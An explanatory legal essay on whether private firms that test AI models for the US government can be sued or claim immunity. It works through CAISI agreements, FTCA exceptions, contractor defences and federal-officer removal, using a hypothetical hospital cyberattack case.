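# Liability and Immunity of Private AI Evaluators Working for the Government

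## Who tests AI for the government, and what they could be sued for

Private AI evaluators are companies and nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a pathogen, or that audit AI developers' safety practices. Some of them do this work for the US government. If an evaluator gets a result wrong and people are harmed, they may sue it, and the evaluator may argue that its government work protects it. Judges would have to settle the dispute using doctrines developed in cases about river engineers, helicopter makers and prison companies. Congress has not yet passed a law on the question, but it has proposals before it, including the FRONTIER Act, which would give some evaluators immunity.

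How much protection an evaluator can claim depends largely on how closely the government directs its work. The government directs evaluators most closely when an agency hires them. It directs them less when developers offer their models to an agency, less still when a statute only requires a developer to find an auditor, and not at all when a developer and an evaluator make a private agreement.

### An agency engages the evaluator

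The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is central to the federal effort. It is part of the Commerce Department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses a third name, in line with a September 2026 presidential order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The contracts and agreements described here predate that change.

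In February 2025 the institute chose Scale AI, a San Francisco company whose main business is training data, as the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. That wording suggests Scale was acting as the government's agent. Scale's own announcement describes a looser partnership in which the two sides would write the tests together, developers of any size could bring their models to Scale, and each developer would decide whether the institute saw the results. Neither account gives the agreement's legal form or says whether the agency paid Scale.

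An evaluator that an agency pays to answer the agency's question is easy to see as the agency's instrument. A testing company that works for developers, and shares results with the government only if the customer agrees, looks more like a private laboratory with an official endorsement. About fifteen months later, Scale AI's blog post *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) described a closer relationship, in which the company builds the benchmarks and runs the tests while the government supplies subject expertise and interprets the results. The post is also a pitch for more commissions of this kind, so a court would want to see the agreement itself.

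The commercial terms are clearer for other evaluators. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), an award notice, lists Battelle, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. The ceiling is $3 million, over a base year and up to four more. NIST used a basic ordering agreement, which sets terms in advance but is not itself a contract under federal procurement rules. Each order creates a contract. CAISI places the orders, according to Intelligence Community News' *NIST CAISI awards Signature Science BOA*. Anyone who wanted to know how tightly the government directed a particular test would therefore have to read the order for it.

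The closest real parallel to the lawsuit imagined below involves a NIST order to Analygence to develop tasks for assessing the cybersecurity capabilities of frontier models (the most advanced ones). HigherGov (2025), a database of federal contracts, lists the order as worth up to $2,095,338 and running from September 2025 to the end of August 2026. NIST agreed to pay by the labour hour rather than a fixed price for a finished product. In an earlier call for contractors, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *NIST Sources Sought*, NIST sought benchmarks and scoring mechanisms, and bidders could offer one or more items from a list of tasks. A firm that writes cyber tasks has a different role from one that runs them and delivers a verdict, and the difference could matter a good deal to a jury.

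Evaluators can also work with the government under a formal agreement without being paid. CAISI's March 2026 agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for confidential computation, is a cooperative research and development agreement, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). Under the federal statute for such agreements, the agency may contribute staff, equipment and services but no money. NIST's AI consortium, which Scale AI joined separately from its testing agreement, is a looser arrangement. It grew to about 280 members, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of its meetings or accomplishments. Membership is poor evidence that the government directed a member to do anything.

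### Developers bring their models to CAISI

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda of understanding in which they agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated the older agreements at about the same time. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards might hide.

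The testers here come from several government agencies. Someone who misreads a result may therefore be a federal employee, and the law treats federal employees' mistakes quite differently from contractors'. Private firms are less directly involved, though they may write the tests.

Government testing of AI models is voluntary. In May 2026 CAISI still had no permanent basis in statute, as Tom's Hardware noted. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which expanded the scheme but kept it voluntary. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the order gave a group of agencies under the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to design a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final decision.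 Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read to create a mandatory licence or pre-clearance.

So a developer that receives a worrying result may release the model anyway, which will make it harder for plaintiffs to prove that a wrong result caused an injury. The order also did not settle who is liable for mistakes. Arnold & Porter listed liability protection as an open question, and noted that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects some sharing of information about security threats, was authorised only until 30 September 2026.

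It has also become less clear who gives the orders at CAISI. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. In November, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, said that CAISI officials were reporting informally to a White House office. The press treated this as a question of independence, but it also bears on liability. An evaluator that claims to have followed government instructions has to show who gave them and with what authority, and informal reporting lines make that harder.

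### A statute makes the developer hire an auditor

Illinois instead requires developers to hire their own auditors. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, with the audits starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Because no federal agency takes part, an auditor cannot claim to have acted under a federal officer. Any protection from liability must come from state law or from the auditor's contract with the developer.

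A legislature can also have the government license the auditors, as the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813 propose. These licensed auditors are usually called independent verification organizations, or IVOs. Licensing gives the government a say in who may audit, but not necessarily in how a particular audit is done. Courts that look for government direction tend to care about control over the audit itself.

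### Developers let assessors in by private agreement

In the autumn of 2026, two developers offered outside evaluators more access than any statute required. Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI (2026) described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. These assessors publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential material and ask for delays.

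Anthropic likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners. The comparison fairly describes their access but not their legal position. A federal bank examiner is a government employee, so someone who complains of a negligent examination has to sue the United States rather than the examiner. METR's staff work for a nonprofit under an agreement with the company they assess, and they have no comparable protection from lawsuits.

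The White House has encouraged such arrangements but does not run them. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). One of its four layers is an independent external auditor or evaluator. The Accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so the companies choose their own auditors and methods. The day before the signing, the Federation of American Scientists had criticised this kind of company control in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), arguing that safety claims still rest entirely on the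 companies' own tests or on vendors that the companies select.

A president's signature on such a document does not make the auditors agents of the government, but it may still increase their exposure to liability. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says that courts and insurers may come to treat voluntary commitments as evidence of what reasonable care requires, even of companies that never signed them. The firm was discussing developers and their customers, but if external testing becomes part of reasonable care for a developer, plaintiffs will soon ask what reasonable care requires of the tester.

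### What can go wrong, and the law that applies

If an evaluator fails a safe model, the developer may lose sales and sue for defamation or breach of contract. The evaluator may also leak the developer's secrets, or lose control of a model it received with the safeguards turned off. If a test agent gets onto a real network, its operator may be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute. Ropes & Gray flagged this risk for companies whose agents access outside systems. The hardest case is an evaluator that passes a dangerous model, because the people who get hurt have no contract with the evaluator and have probably never heard of it.

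Those people would mostly rely on state law. A person who sues over an injury usually alleges negligence, and must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused actual harm. State courts hear most such suits. Federal courts hear only the cases that the Constitution and Congress assign to them, mainly disputes about federal law and disputes over larger sums between citizens of different states. A federal judge who hears a negligence suit generally applies the state's negligence law.

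Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress partly consented in the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) of 1946, which lets people sue the United States for the negligence of its employees, roughly as if it were a private person in the state where the negligence occurred. The United States replaces the employee as the defendant. The claimant must first file a claim with the agency, and if the case goes to court, a judge decides it without a jury.

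The government's consent to be sued has large exceptions. One of them, the discretionary-function exception, bars claims that attack an official's policy choices. Courts ask whether the official had a choice and, if so, whether it was the kind that policy considerations might guide. *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) is a useful precedent for testers. The family of an infant who caught polio from an oral vaccine alleged that officials had licensed it without first receiving test data that regulations required. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed because officials have no discretion to ignore a fixed rule. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Court protected regulators who had become involved in the daily running of a troubled savings and loan, because even routine supervision can involve policy judgments. *Gaubert* would protect the bank examiner in Anthropic's comparison.

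A separate exception covers misrepresentation, libel, slander and interference with contracts. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the buyers of a house overpaid after relying on a careless federal appraisal, and the Supreme Court held that they could not recover from the government. A mistaken test report looks much like a mistaken appraisal, but the comparison is weaker when the plaintiffs never saw the report and suffered bodily injury rather than financial loss.

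The FTCA's most important gap for private evaluators is its definition of a federal agency, which excludes "any contractor with the United States". The government does not pay for a contractor's negligence, and the contractor is not dismissed from the suit as an employee would be. Federal money and federal standards are not enough to change a contractor's status. In *United States v. Orleans* (1976), the Supreme Court asked instead whether the government supervised the organisation's day-to-day operations. Under that test, an evaluator with its own laboratory, staff and methods will usually be a contractor.

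A contractor therefore has no automatic protection, but it may seek protection in three ways. It may try to move a state suit to federal court under 28 U.S.C. § 1442(a)(1), which allows removal by federal officers and those "acting under" them. Removal changes the judge and the jury pool but does not decide fault. The contractor may also raise a merits defence, which is a reason why it is not liable. For example, the Yearsley defence is for contractors who did what the government validly authorised and directed, and the Boyle defence is for cases where a state claim conflicts with a choice the government made in its contract. Finally, the contractor may claim immunity from suit, which is a right not to go through the litigation at all.

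Much of the practical difference between immunity from suit and a merits defence is when the defendant can appeal. A defendant claiming immunity from suit can generally appeal at once if the trial judge rejects the claim. A defendant with a merits defence may win early, but if the judge rejects the defence, it must usually go through disclosure of documents, depositions and perhaps a trial before it can appeal that ruling. A large contractor can absorb the expense, but a small testing nonprofit might run out of money before an appeal court rules in its favour.

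### The hospital case

Suppose CAISI engages a private evaluator to test how well a new model can carry out cyberattacks, and supplies a written protocol and a danger threshold. The evaluator reports that the model falls below the threshold, and the developer releases it. Criminals then use the model to break into a hospital network and shut it down. The hospital diverts ambulances and stops operations, and patients are injured. The patients sue the evaluator for negligence in state court.

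Plaintiffs could also sue the developer, the hospital and the criminals, if anyone finds them. A suit against the United States would probably fail, because CAISI's choice of threshold and protocol looks like a policy choice, which the FTCA exempts, and the FTCA does not cover the contractor's own errors. The evaluator is a more attractive target because its whole job was to spot this danger. Whether a suit against it succeeds depends on what it did, and three versions of the facts show how the doctrines differ.

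- Protocol followed: the evaluator ran every test exactly as CAISI wrote it. The fault lay in the protocol, which, say, cut each attempt off after an hour when the model needed three.
- Own judgment: the protocol was silent on how many times to repeat a failed task and which software tools to give the model. The evaluator settled on five tries and basic tools. A more generous set-up would have put the model over the threshold.
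- Skipped test: the protocol required a simulated intrusion into a complete company network. The evaluator ran short of time, left the exercise out and reported a result below the threshold all the same.

If CAISI's own staff had done the evaluation, the patients would be suing the United States. If the staff had followed the protocol, the patients would in effect be challenging the protocol itself, and the discretionary-function exception would probably defeat their claim. If the staff had skipped a mandatory test, that exception would not apply under *Berkovitz*, though the misrepresentation exception might still bar the claim. The outcome is less certain if the staff had used their own judgment. Running five tries rather than fifty could be a policy choice about how to use scarce testing time, which the discretionary-function exception protects, or a technical error, which it does not.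 A private evaluator cannot invoke the FTCA exceptions, but its defences depend on much the same facts.

In every version the patients also have a problem with causation. CAISI could not have blocked the release, so the patients must show that a correct report would have led the developer to hold the model back or strengthen its safeguards. The developer's willingness to submit the model is some evidence that it would have listened. The evaluator's lawyers would also argue that the criminals' decision to attack broke the chain of causation, and the patients would reply that the test was meant to assess the risk of such an attack.

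There was no apparent lawsuit against a private evaluator by the end of 2026. In November, Arnold & Porter still listed suits citing the White House Accord among the developments to watch for. That month, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to halt frontier AI development, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026). Those defendants are all developers. A suit against an evaluator could still exist in a state court, where a new filing can easily go unnoticed.

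## Three views on who should bear the loss

If nobody catches the criminals in the hospital case, the loss must fall on the patients, the developer, the evaluator or the taxpayer. Business groups think a firm working for the government should share the government's protection. Consumer and civil-liberties groups think a careless evaluator should be liable like any other careless professional, and the federal government has taken much the same position. Others want legislators to write a special rule, though they disagree about whether it should shield evaluators or put insurers' money at risk.

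The business groups and their opponents set out their positions in a case that did not involve AI. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, detainees at a private immigration detention centre in Aurora, Colorado, sued the company that ran it. They alleged that GEO forced them to clean the building under threat of punishment and paid them a dollar a day for other jobs. GEO raised the Yearsley defence, the trial judge rejected it, and GEO tried to appeal immediately. Outside groups that were not parties to the case advised the court through amicus briefs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Yearsley is a merits defence, so a contractor whose defence is rejected has no right to an immediate appeal, according to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm that had filed a brief on GEO's side. The ruling left open how much protection contractors should have, and Congress could still give evaluators more.

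### Share the government's protection

Suppose a CAISI employee and a hired evaluator run the same test from the same protocol, and both miss the danger. The patients can sue the evaluator but not the employee. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* centers on this unfairness and relies on *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012). In that case, a city had hired a private lawyer to help investigate a firefighter, and the Supreme Court gave the lawyer the qualified immunity that a city employee would have had, so he was liable only if he violated a clearly established right. The Court worried that without immunity, lawsuits would leave outside helpers "holding the bag" for work they did alongside immune officials.

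This reasoning suits evaluators well, because the government hires them for expertise it lacks, and people with rare skills can choose other clients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also argued that a contractor that fears lawsuits will make over-cautious recommendations, and officials will then act on flawed advice. It listed auditing and cybersecurity among the industries that depend on the protection.

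The Professional Services Council, a trade association of more than 400 government contractors, focused on the cost of lawsuits. Two-thirds of its members are small businesses, which can least afford a long defence. In the litigation over 3M's military earplugs, the defendants had spent more than $370 million on their defence by May 2024. Long lawsuits also raise insurance premiums, and the government pays the increase when a contract reimburses the contractor's costs. Firms competing for fixed-price contracts bid higher or don't bid, and the reduced competition raises prices further.

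Lawsuits against contractors also take up government staff time. When plaintiffs sued the contractor KBR over burn pits at military bases, dozens of government lawyers had to attend hearings and depositions and review and produce hundreds of thousands of records. CAISI is far smaller than the Pentagon, and it would have good reason not to want its test protocols disclosed in a lawsuit.

Business groups made a related argument in *Chevron v. Plaquemines Parish*, in which oil companies that had refined aviation fuel for the government wanted to move a Louisiana parish's lawsuit to federal court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and National Association of Manufacturers' *Brief for the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2025) argues that private firms do not make the policies they help carry out and should not be blamed when those policies are unpopular. It adds that a contractor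 should not lose access to federal court for using its own judgment. Agencies often specify a result and leave the method to the contractor, and much model testing works this way. A suit over a model that CAISI had helped to test could easily become a trial of federal AI policy before a local jury.

Evaluators have a further argument that helicopter makers lack. Developers can sue them over a negative finding and victims can sue them over a positive one, and their fee is tiny compared with the losses on either side. A sensible evaluator might therefore hedge its reports so heavily that nobody could use them, or stop doing the work.

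Calls for an evaluator safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who meet certain conditions, began with concern about retaliation by AI developers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues argued that AI companies' terms of service discouraged independent safety research because researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. They asked companies to promise not to retaliate against good-faith research that followed rules on disclosing flaws. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) renews the call for a safe harbour.

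However, a company's promise binds only that company and does not prevent claims from patients. Protecting evaluators from only one kind of suit could also distort their results. An evaluator that only victims can sue has a reason to fail doubtful models, while one that only developers can sue has a reason to pass them. If the aim is honest results, the protection should probably cover both kinds of suit or neither.

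The best reply to the business groups is that there is little evidence of the harm they predict. Before the *GEO* ruling, five federal appeals circuits, with about half the US population, already denied contractors an early appeal. The *Brief of Roderick & Solange MacArthur Justice Center, Institute for Justice* (2025), filed with the Cato Institute, said the predicted harm had not occurred there. The Professional Services Council reported that some firms were reluctant to bid for detention work, partly because of lawsuits, but it did not name any. It also pointed out that almost 25,000 fewer businesses won defence contracts in 2020 than in 2011, but did not show that litigation caused the drop. This evidence mostly concerns the right to an early appeal, and it does not show how contractors would behave if they lost the legal defence altogether.

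One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's examples also supports the other side. After a data breach at a firm that ran background checks for the federal personnel office, people whose information it held sued. The Chamber's brief cites the case as a warning that lawsuits could drive security experts away from government work. But the appeals court let the suit proceed because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that the firm ignored both the agency's instructions and federal standards. An evaluator that skipped a required test would be in much the same position. Even the business groups' version of the Yearsley defence would not protect it, because that version covers contractors that follow express instructions.

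The worry that liability will make contractors too cautious is also weaker for safety testers. A tester that fears a lawsuit may run the test again, which might benefit the public.

### Make evaluators answer for carelessness

The opposing view starts from an old rule that sovereign immunity belongs only to the sovereign. The federal government took this position against GEO, although its agencies depend on contractors. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* (2025) distinguishes immunities from privileges. An immunity protects people even if they acted wrongly, and they generally cannot pass it on because it depends on who they are. A privilege makes an otherwise wrongful act lawful, and the holder can often share it. For example, a sheriff may arrest a suspect when there is probable cause, and a citizen who helps with the arrest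 also acts lawfully.

On this view, the Yearsley defence gives a contractor the government's privilege but not its immunity. A contractor that follows valid instructions wins because it did nothing unlawful, and one that departs from them has no special protection.

The distinction could hurt even an evaluator that followed the protocol exactly. The government may lawfully take land for a river project if it pays for it, so its builder can share that privilege. It is less clear that the government has a privilege to test carelessly. If CAISI's protocol was negligent, the discretionary-function exception would probably stop the patients from suing the United States, but that exception works like an immunity because it blocks the suit without making the conduct lawful. A patient's lawyer might therefore argue that the evaluator has no privilege to share, though the Department of Justice was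 not discussing evaluators and did not draw this conclusion.

Officials receive immunity partly so that they will use their discretion without fear of being sued. Public Citizen (2025), a nonprofit consumer advocacy group, argued that contractors have no governmental discretion to protect and that the Yearsley defence covers them only when they obey lawful instructions. An evaluator that decided for itself to use five attempts and basic software tools would therefore have to defend those choices in the ordinary way, by showing that they were reasonable.

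Public Citizen also cited *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), in which the Supreme Court refused qualified immunity to guards at a private prison, partly because market pressure already disciplines private firms. That reasoning is fairly persuasive for a contracted evaluator, which may lose CAISI's next order after a bad mistake, but weak for a licensed verifier whose customer is the developer, because the market may reward the verifier for leniency.

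This view gets much of its moral force from the patients' position. In *Yearsley*, a contractor's work on the Missouri River washed away about 95 acres of the plaintiffs' land. The contractor was not liable, but the owners could seek compensation from the government. The hospital's patients probably could not, because of the FTCA's exceptions. The Professional Services Council complained that plaintiffs go after contractors because the government is so good at defending itself. That is also the best reason to keep contractors liable, because if they share the government's immunity, a person injured by both may be unable to recover from either.

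Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, argued that contractors are not part of the government for purposes of immunity. Federal procurement rules forbid agencies to hire contractors for "inherently governmental functions", tasks so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. Contractors work at arm's length and for their own benefit, so the group saw no reason to extend sovereign immunity to them.

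If deciding whether a model is dangerous is an inherently governmental function, CAISI should not have hired a contractor to do it. Otherwise, the evaluator looks like a business selling a service. The evaluator's best answer is that it measures and advises while officials decide. The rules allow contractors to do work closely associated with governmental functions under closer supervision, and an evaluator in that category could at least point to the supervision as evidence of federal direction.

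Opponents of immunity also worry about delay, since injured patients can seldom wait a decade for money to pay for their care. By September 2025, the detainees' suit against GEO was nearly eleven years old and had not got past summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can decide claims without a trial. GEO had appealed along the way, and the legal newsletter Law Dork described the attempt to win immediate appeals as a way of avoiding accountability.

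The federal government took a milder position than its allies. The Department of Justice called the Yearsley defence critically important to contractors. It suggested that trial judges allow early appeals in suitable cases, and that the Supreme Court could adopt a rule permitting them more widely. The department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Appellant* (2024) had backed GEO in a separate case involving Washington State.

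Ordinary liability is hardest to justify for small evaluators. The Department of Justice argued that contractors can build the risk of lawsuits into their prices, and a large company with hundreds of contracts can. But NIST's agreement covering five chemical and biological evaluators had a ceiling of $3 million, and no plausible mark-up on that amount would cover a mass-injury claim. OpenMined cannot charge for the risk at all, because its agreement with CAISI bars the agency from paying it.

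Protecting evaluators only when they follow the government's protocol also discourages them from improving a weak one, because departing from it could expose them to liability. The Boyle defence partly addresses this by requiring contractors to warn the government of dangers that they know about and it does not. That duty would not extend to a flaw that an evaluator only suspected and had no incentive to investigate.

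Victims could still sue the developer, which chose to release the model and makes money from it, so the claim that they would have nobody to sue is also too strong.

### Let legislators write the rule

The MacArthur Justice Center, Institute for Justice and Cato Institute argued that courts should not invent an immunity for contractors, because legislators should weigh its public benefits against the harm to victims. They noted that Congress has written such rules before, as in a statute that protects some charitable annuities and trusts from antitrust suits and expressly includes the right not to bear the cost of discovery and trial. The three groups were opposing immunity for GEO, but people who want protection for AI evaluators can accept their argument and ask Congress to provide it.

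Fathom, a nonprofit, and the sponsors of licensing bills such as the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813 want developers to let independent verifiers examine them. A government body would license the verifiers, set the outcomes it wants and be able to withdraw a licence. In return, the law would give the participants some protection from lawsuits. The bills differ on who gets the protection and how strong it is.

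Supporters argue that specialist verifiers can update technical standards every time models improve, while a legislature cannot. They also object to leaving the standard of care to juries, which decide after an accident and may decide differently from state to state. Verification happens before a model hurts anyone, and protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to volunteer for it. Evaluators would benefit too, since a small nonprofit could know its potential liability before accepting a job instead of guessing how a judge would apply a 1940 case about river construction.

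This approach could also protect an evaluator that used its own judgment, which the contractor defences may not. Under a licensing scheme, protection could depend on whether the verifier followed the terms of its licence, rather than on proof that a federal official had chosen, for example, five attempts instead of fifty.

This trade has an obvious weakness because the developer usually pays the verifier. Protecting verifiers from victims' lawsuits would remove the outsiders with the strongest motive to expose careless work. The licensing body would have to notice that a verifier had become too lenient, and might do so only after a disaster. Withdrawing the licence would punish the verifier but would not compensate victims. Supporters can answer that a statute could deny protection for serious misconduct, require verifiers to disclose conflicts of interest and have the licensing body check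 a sample of their work, and the merit of the trade depends on those conditions.

The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, has proposed a rival rule that would require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that has to pay when a model causes harm has a reason to find out how dangerous the model is. It might run its own tests or hire an evaluator, then charge a higher premium for a riskier model, insist on better safeguards or refuse cover. Unlike a verifier, which collects its fee even if its assessment is wrong, an insurer loses money when it misjudges the risk.

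Under compulsory insurance, the patients in the hospital case would have an insured defendant, so they would have less reason to sue a testing nonprofit. Most evaluators would advise insurers, which would care a great deal about accuracy.

The proposal depends on the developer being liable. If the patients could not prove that the developer was careless, its insurer would owe them nothing. Insurers also have little experience to draw on when pricing a rare catastrophe, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. A policy limit would cap the insurer's losses, but it would also weaken the insurer's incentive to prevent the worst outcomes.

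Compulsory insurance might not keep evaluators out of court either. An insurer that pays a claim can often take over its customer's right to recover from others who contributed to the loss. After paying the hospital's patients, the developer's insurer might sue the evaluator that had reported the model to be below the threshold. Evaluators would then face a plaintiff with more money and better experts than the patients. To protect evaluators, a statute or the contract between developer and evaluator would have to rule out such suits.

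### Where the disagreements lie

All sides would protect some evaluators, at least in principle, but not others. They disagree most about an evaluator that worked for CAISI but made important choices itself. The manufacturers think helping an agency with its task is enough to justify hearing the case in federal court, even if the contract leaves the method open. Public Citizen would require explicit instructions before it allowed a defence. So a court needs to know whether the evaluator was under federal direction, and then whether the government chose the particular conduct that the patients complain about. An evaluator could meet the first requirement but not the second if, for example, CAISI supervised the project closely but never discussed how many times to repeat a failed task.

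Whether evaluation is a governmental function matters most to an evaluator that cannot point to government instructions. It would have to argue that the work deserves protection because the public needs it done and officials would otherwise have to do it. The procurement rules make that argument difficult but do not defeat it, since private laboratories, accountants and engineers have long advised governments without becoming part of them.

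Without immunity, a careless evaluator may still not be liable, although the policy debate tends to assume it would be. The patients never dealt with the evaluator, and a state court could hold that the evaluator owed them no duty of care. An evaluator in that state would have little need for protection from the patients' claims, but would still want protection from the developer's. In a state that did recognise a duty, both sides would have a much stronger case for legislation, because evaluators would want protection from the duty and victims' advocates would want to preserve it.

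The remaining disagreement is about how a shield would change evaluators' behaviour. It might bring more capable evaluators into the work and make them franker, or it might make them careless. The amicus briefs contain little evidence either way about people whose job is to find danger, as opposed to people who build things or run detention centres. The effect probably also depends on who pays. A shield may do little damage when CAISI hires the evaluator, because CAISI wants to know the truth. A developer would usually like to hear that its model is safe, so the threat of a victim's lawsuit may be one of the few pressures on a verifier it hires to report problems.

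## Moving a state lawsuit to federal court

The patients in the hospital case would probably sue in their local state court, where some of the jurors may have used the hospital. The evaluator would then have about a month to move the case to federal court, which is called removal, by filing a notice there. The state court must then stop work on the case. If the patients think it belongs in state court, they can ask the federal judge to send it back, which is called a remand.

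Removal changes the judge, the pool of jurors and the procedure, but not the state negligence law used to decide who was at fault. A defendant whose best argument concerns a federal contract will usually want a federal judge, who hears such arguments often.

An evaluator can sometimes move the case to federal court without a special statute because it comes from a different state than the patients. The patients can usually prevent this by also suing the hospital, since a single defendant from their own state keeps the case in state court. A federal defence does not normally allow the move, because the plaintiff's own claim ordinarily has to depend on federal law, and a negligence claim doesn't.

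Federal-officer removal gets around both obstacles. It also normally moves the whole suit. If the patients sued the evaluator, the developer and the hospital together, the evaluator's link to CAISI would bring all three into federal court, including a developer that could not have moved the case itself.

### What the evaluator has to show

Section 1442(a)(1) of the U.S. Code (*Federal officers or agencies sued or prosecuted*) allows a federal officer "or any person acting under that officer" to remove a suit from state to federal court if it is "for or relating to any act under color of such office". According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), an officer acts under colour of office when acting within the scope of official duties, or with actual or apparent legal authority connected to the post.

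The rule dates from near the end of the War of 1812, when New England shipowners were suing the customs officers who enforced an unpopular trade embargo. Congress let those officers, and anyone "aiding or assisting" them, move the suits to federal court. The Supreme Court recounts this history in *Watson v. Philip Morris Companies, Inc.* (2007), which is also the leading case on private testing. One of its examples of a private helper is a driver for prohibition agents. In the 1920s Maryland charged him and the agents with a murder during a raid on a distillery. The Court at the time denied the group's removal for unrelated reasons, but said the driver had the same right to it as the agents because he worked under their orders.

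Companies and nonprofits count as persons, so an evaluator's first difficulty is showing that it was "acting under" a federal officer. In *Watson* the Court said that this relationship typically involves "subjection, guidance, or control", and that the private party must be trying to help carry out the federal superior's own tasks. Simply obeying the law does not count as help. If it did, every taxpayer who filed a return could claim to be acting under the tax authorities.

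The suit must also relate to what the evaluator did in that role, and the evaluator must have a federal defence. The Constitution limits the cases federal courts can hear, and without a federal defence a state negligence suit would raise no federal issue. The defence only has to be plausible, because requiring proof at this stage would mean trying the case to decide which court should try it. An evaluator would most naturally raise the Yearsley defence, but the Boyle defence could also meet the requirement. In *Magnin v. Teledyne Cont'l Motors* (1996), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, accepted an even looser defence, a defendant's assertion that he had done everything federal law required of him.

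A defendant ordinarily cannot appeal a federal judge's decision to remand a case to state court, a rule meant to keep disputes over which court hears the suit from delaying it. Section 1447(d) makes an exception for federal-officer removal. In a 2021 case between BP and the city of Baltimore, the Supreme Court held that the appeal covers the whole remand order, so an evaluator that had also relied on its out-of-state citizenship could have that argument reviewed too.

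The exception seems odd given the *GEO* ruling. An evaluator can immediately appeal an order sending its case back to state court, but if its Yearsley defence fails, it must usually go through a trial before it can appeal. If the federal judge keeps the case, the patients generally have to wait until it ends to appeal that decision.

### What "relating to" means after *Chevron*

The Supreme Court widened the route to federal court on 17 April 2026 in *Chevron USA Inc. v. Plaquemines Parish, Louisiana* (2026). Plaquemines and other Louisiana parishes had filed 42 suits in 2013 under a state law that requires permits for oil production and certain other uses of the coast. The law exempts uses that began legally before 1980, so the parishes tried to show that some of the oil companies' uses had begun illegally during the Second World War. Their expert criticised Chevron for drilling vertically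 and for using canals instead of roads and earthen pits instead of steel tanks.

At the time, Chevron's predecessor was also refining aviation fuel for the military, which needed about 4,000 barrels a day in June 1940 and 636,000 by 1944. Some of the crude oil from Plaquemines went to the company's refinery in Texas. The federal contract covered the refining but did not specify how the company should get its crude oil. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, therefore held that a suit about drilling did not relate to the federal work and left the case in state court.

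All eight justices who took part thought this was wrong. (Justice Alito sat out because he owned stock in the parent company of one of the defendants, according to SCOTUSblog.) Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them that a suit can relate to federal duties even if those duties neither required nor strictly caused the conduct the plaintiffs challenge, but that the link must not be "tenuous, remote, or peripheral". His example of too weak a link was a suit over what an oil company had told consumers about climate change, which did not relate to the fuel it had produced for the government decades earlier.

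Chevron's drilling was closely linked to its government contract. The drilling methods let it produce more crude oil faster, and the oil went into the fuel. Although the contract did not cover drilling, the government had taken an interest in it. Federal officials had listed the field as critical to the war programme, and federal regulations required the vertical drilling that the parish objected to.

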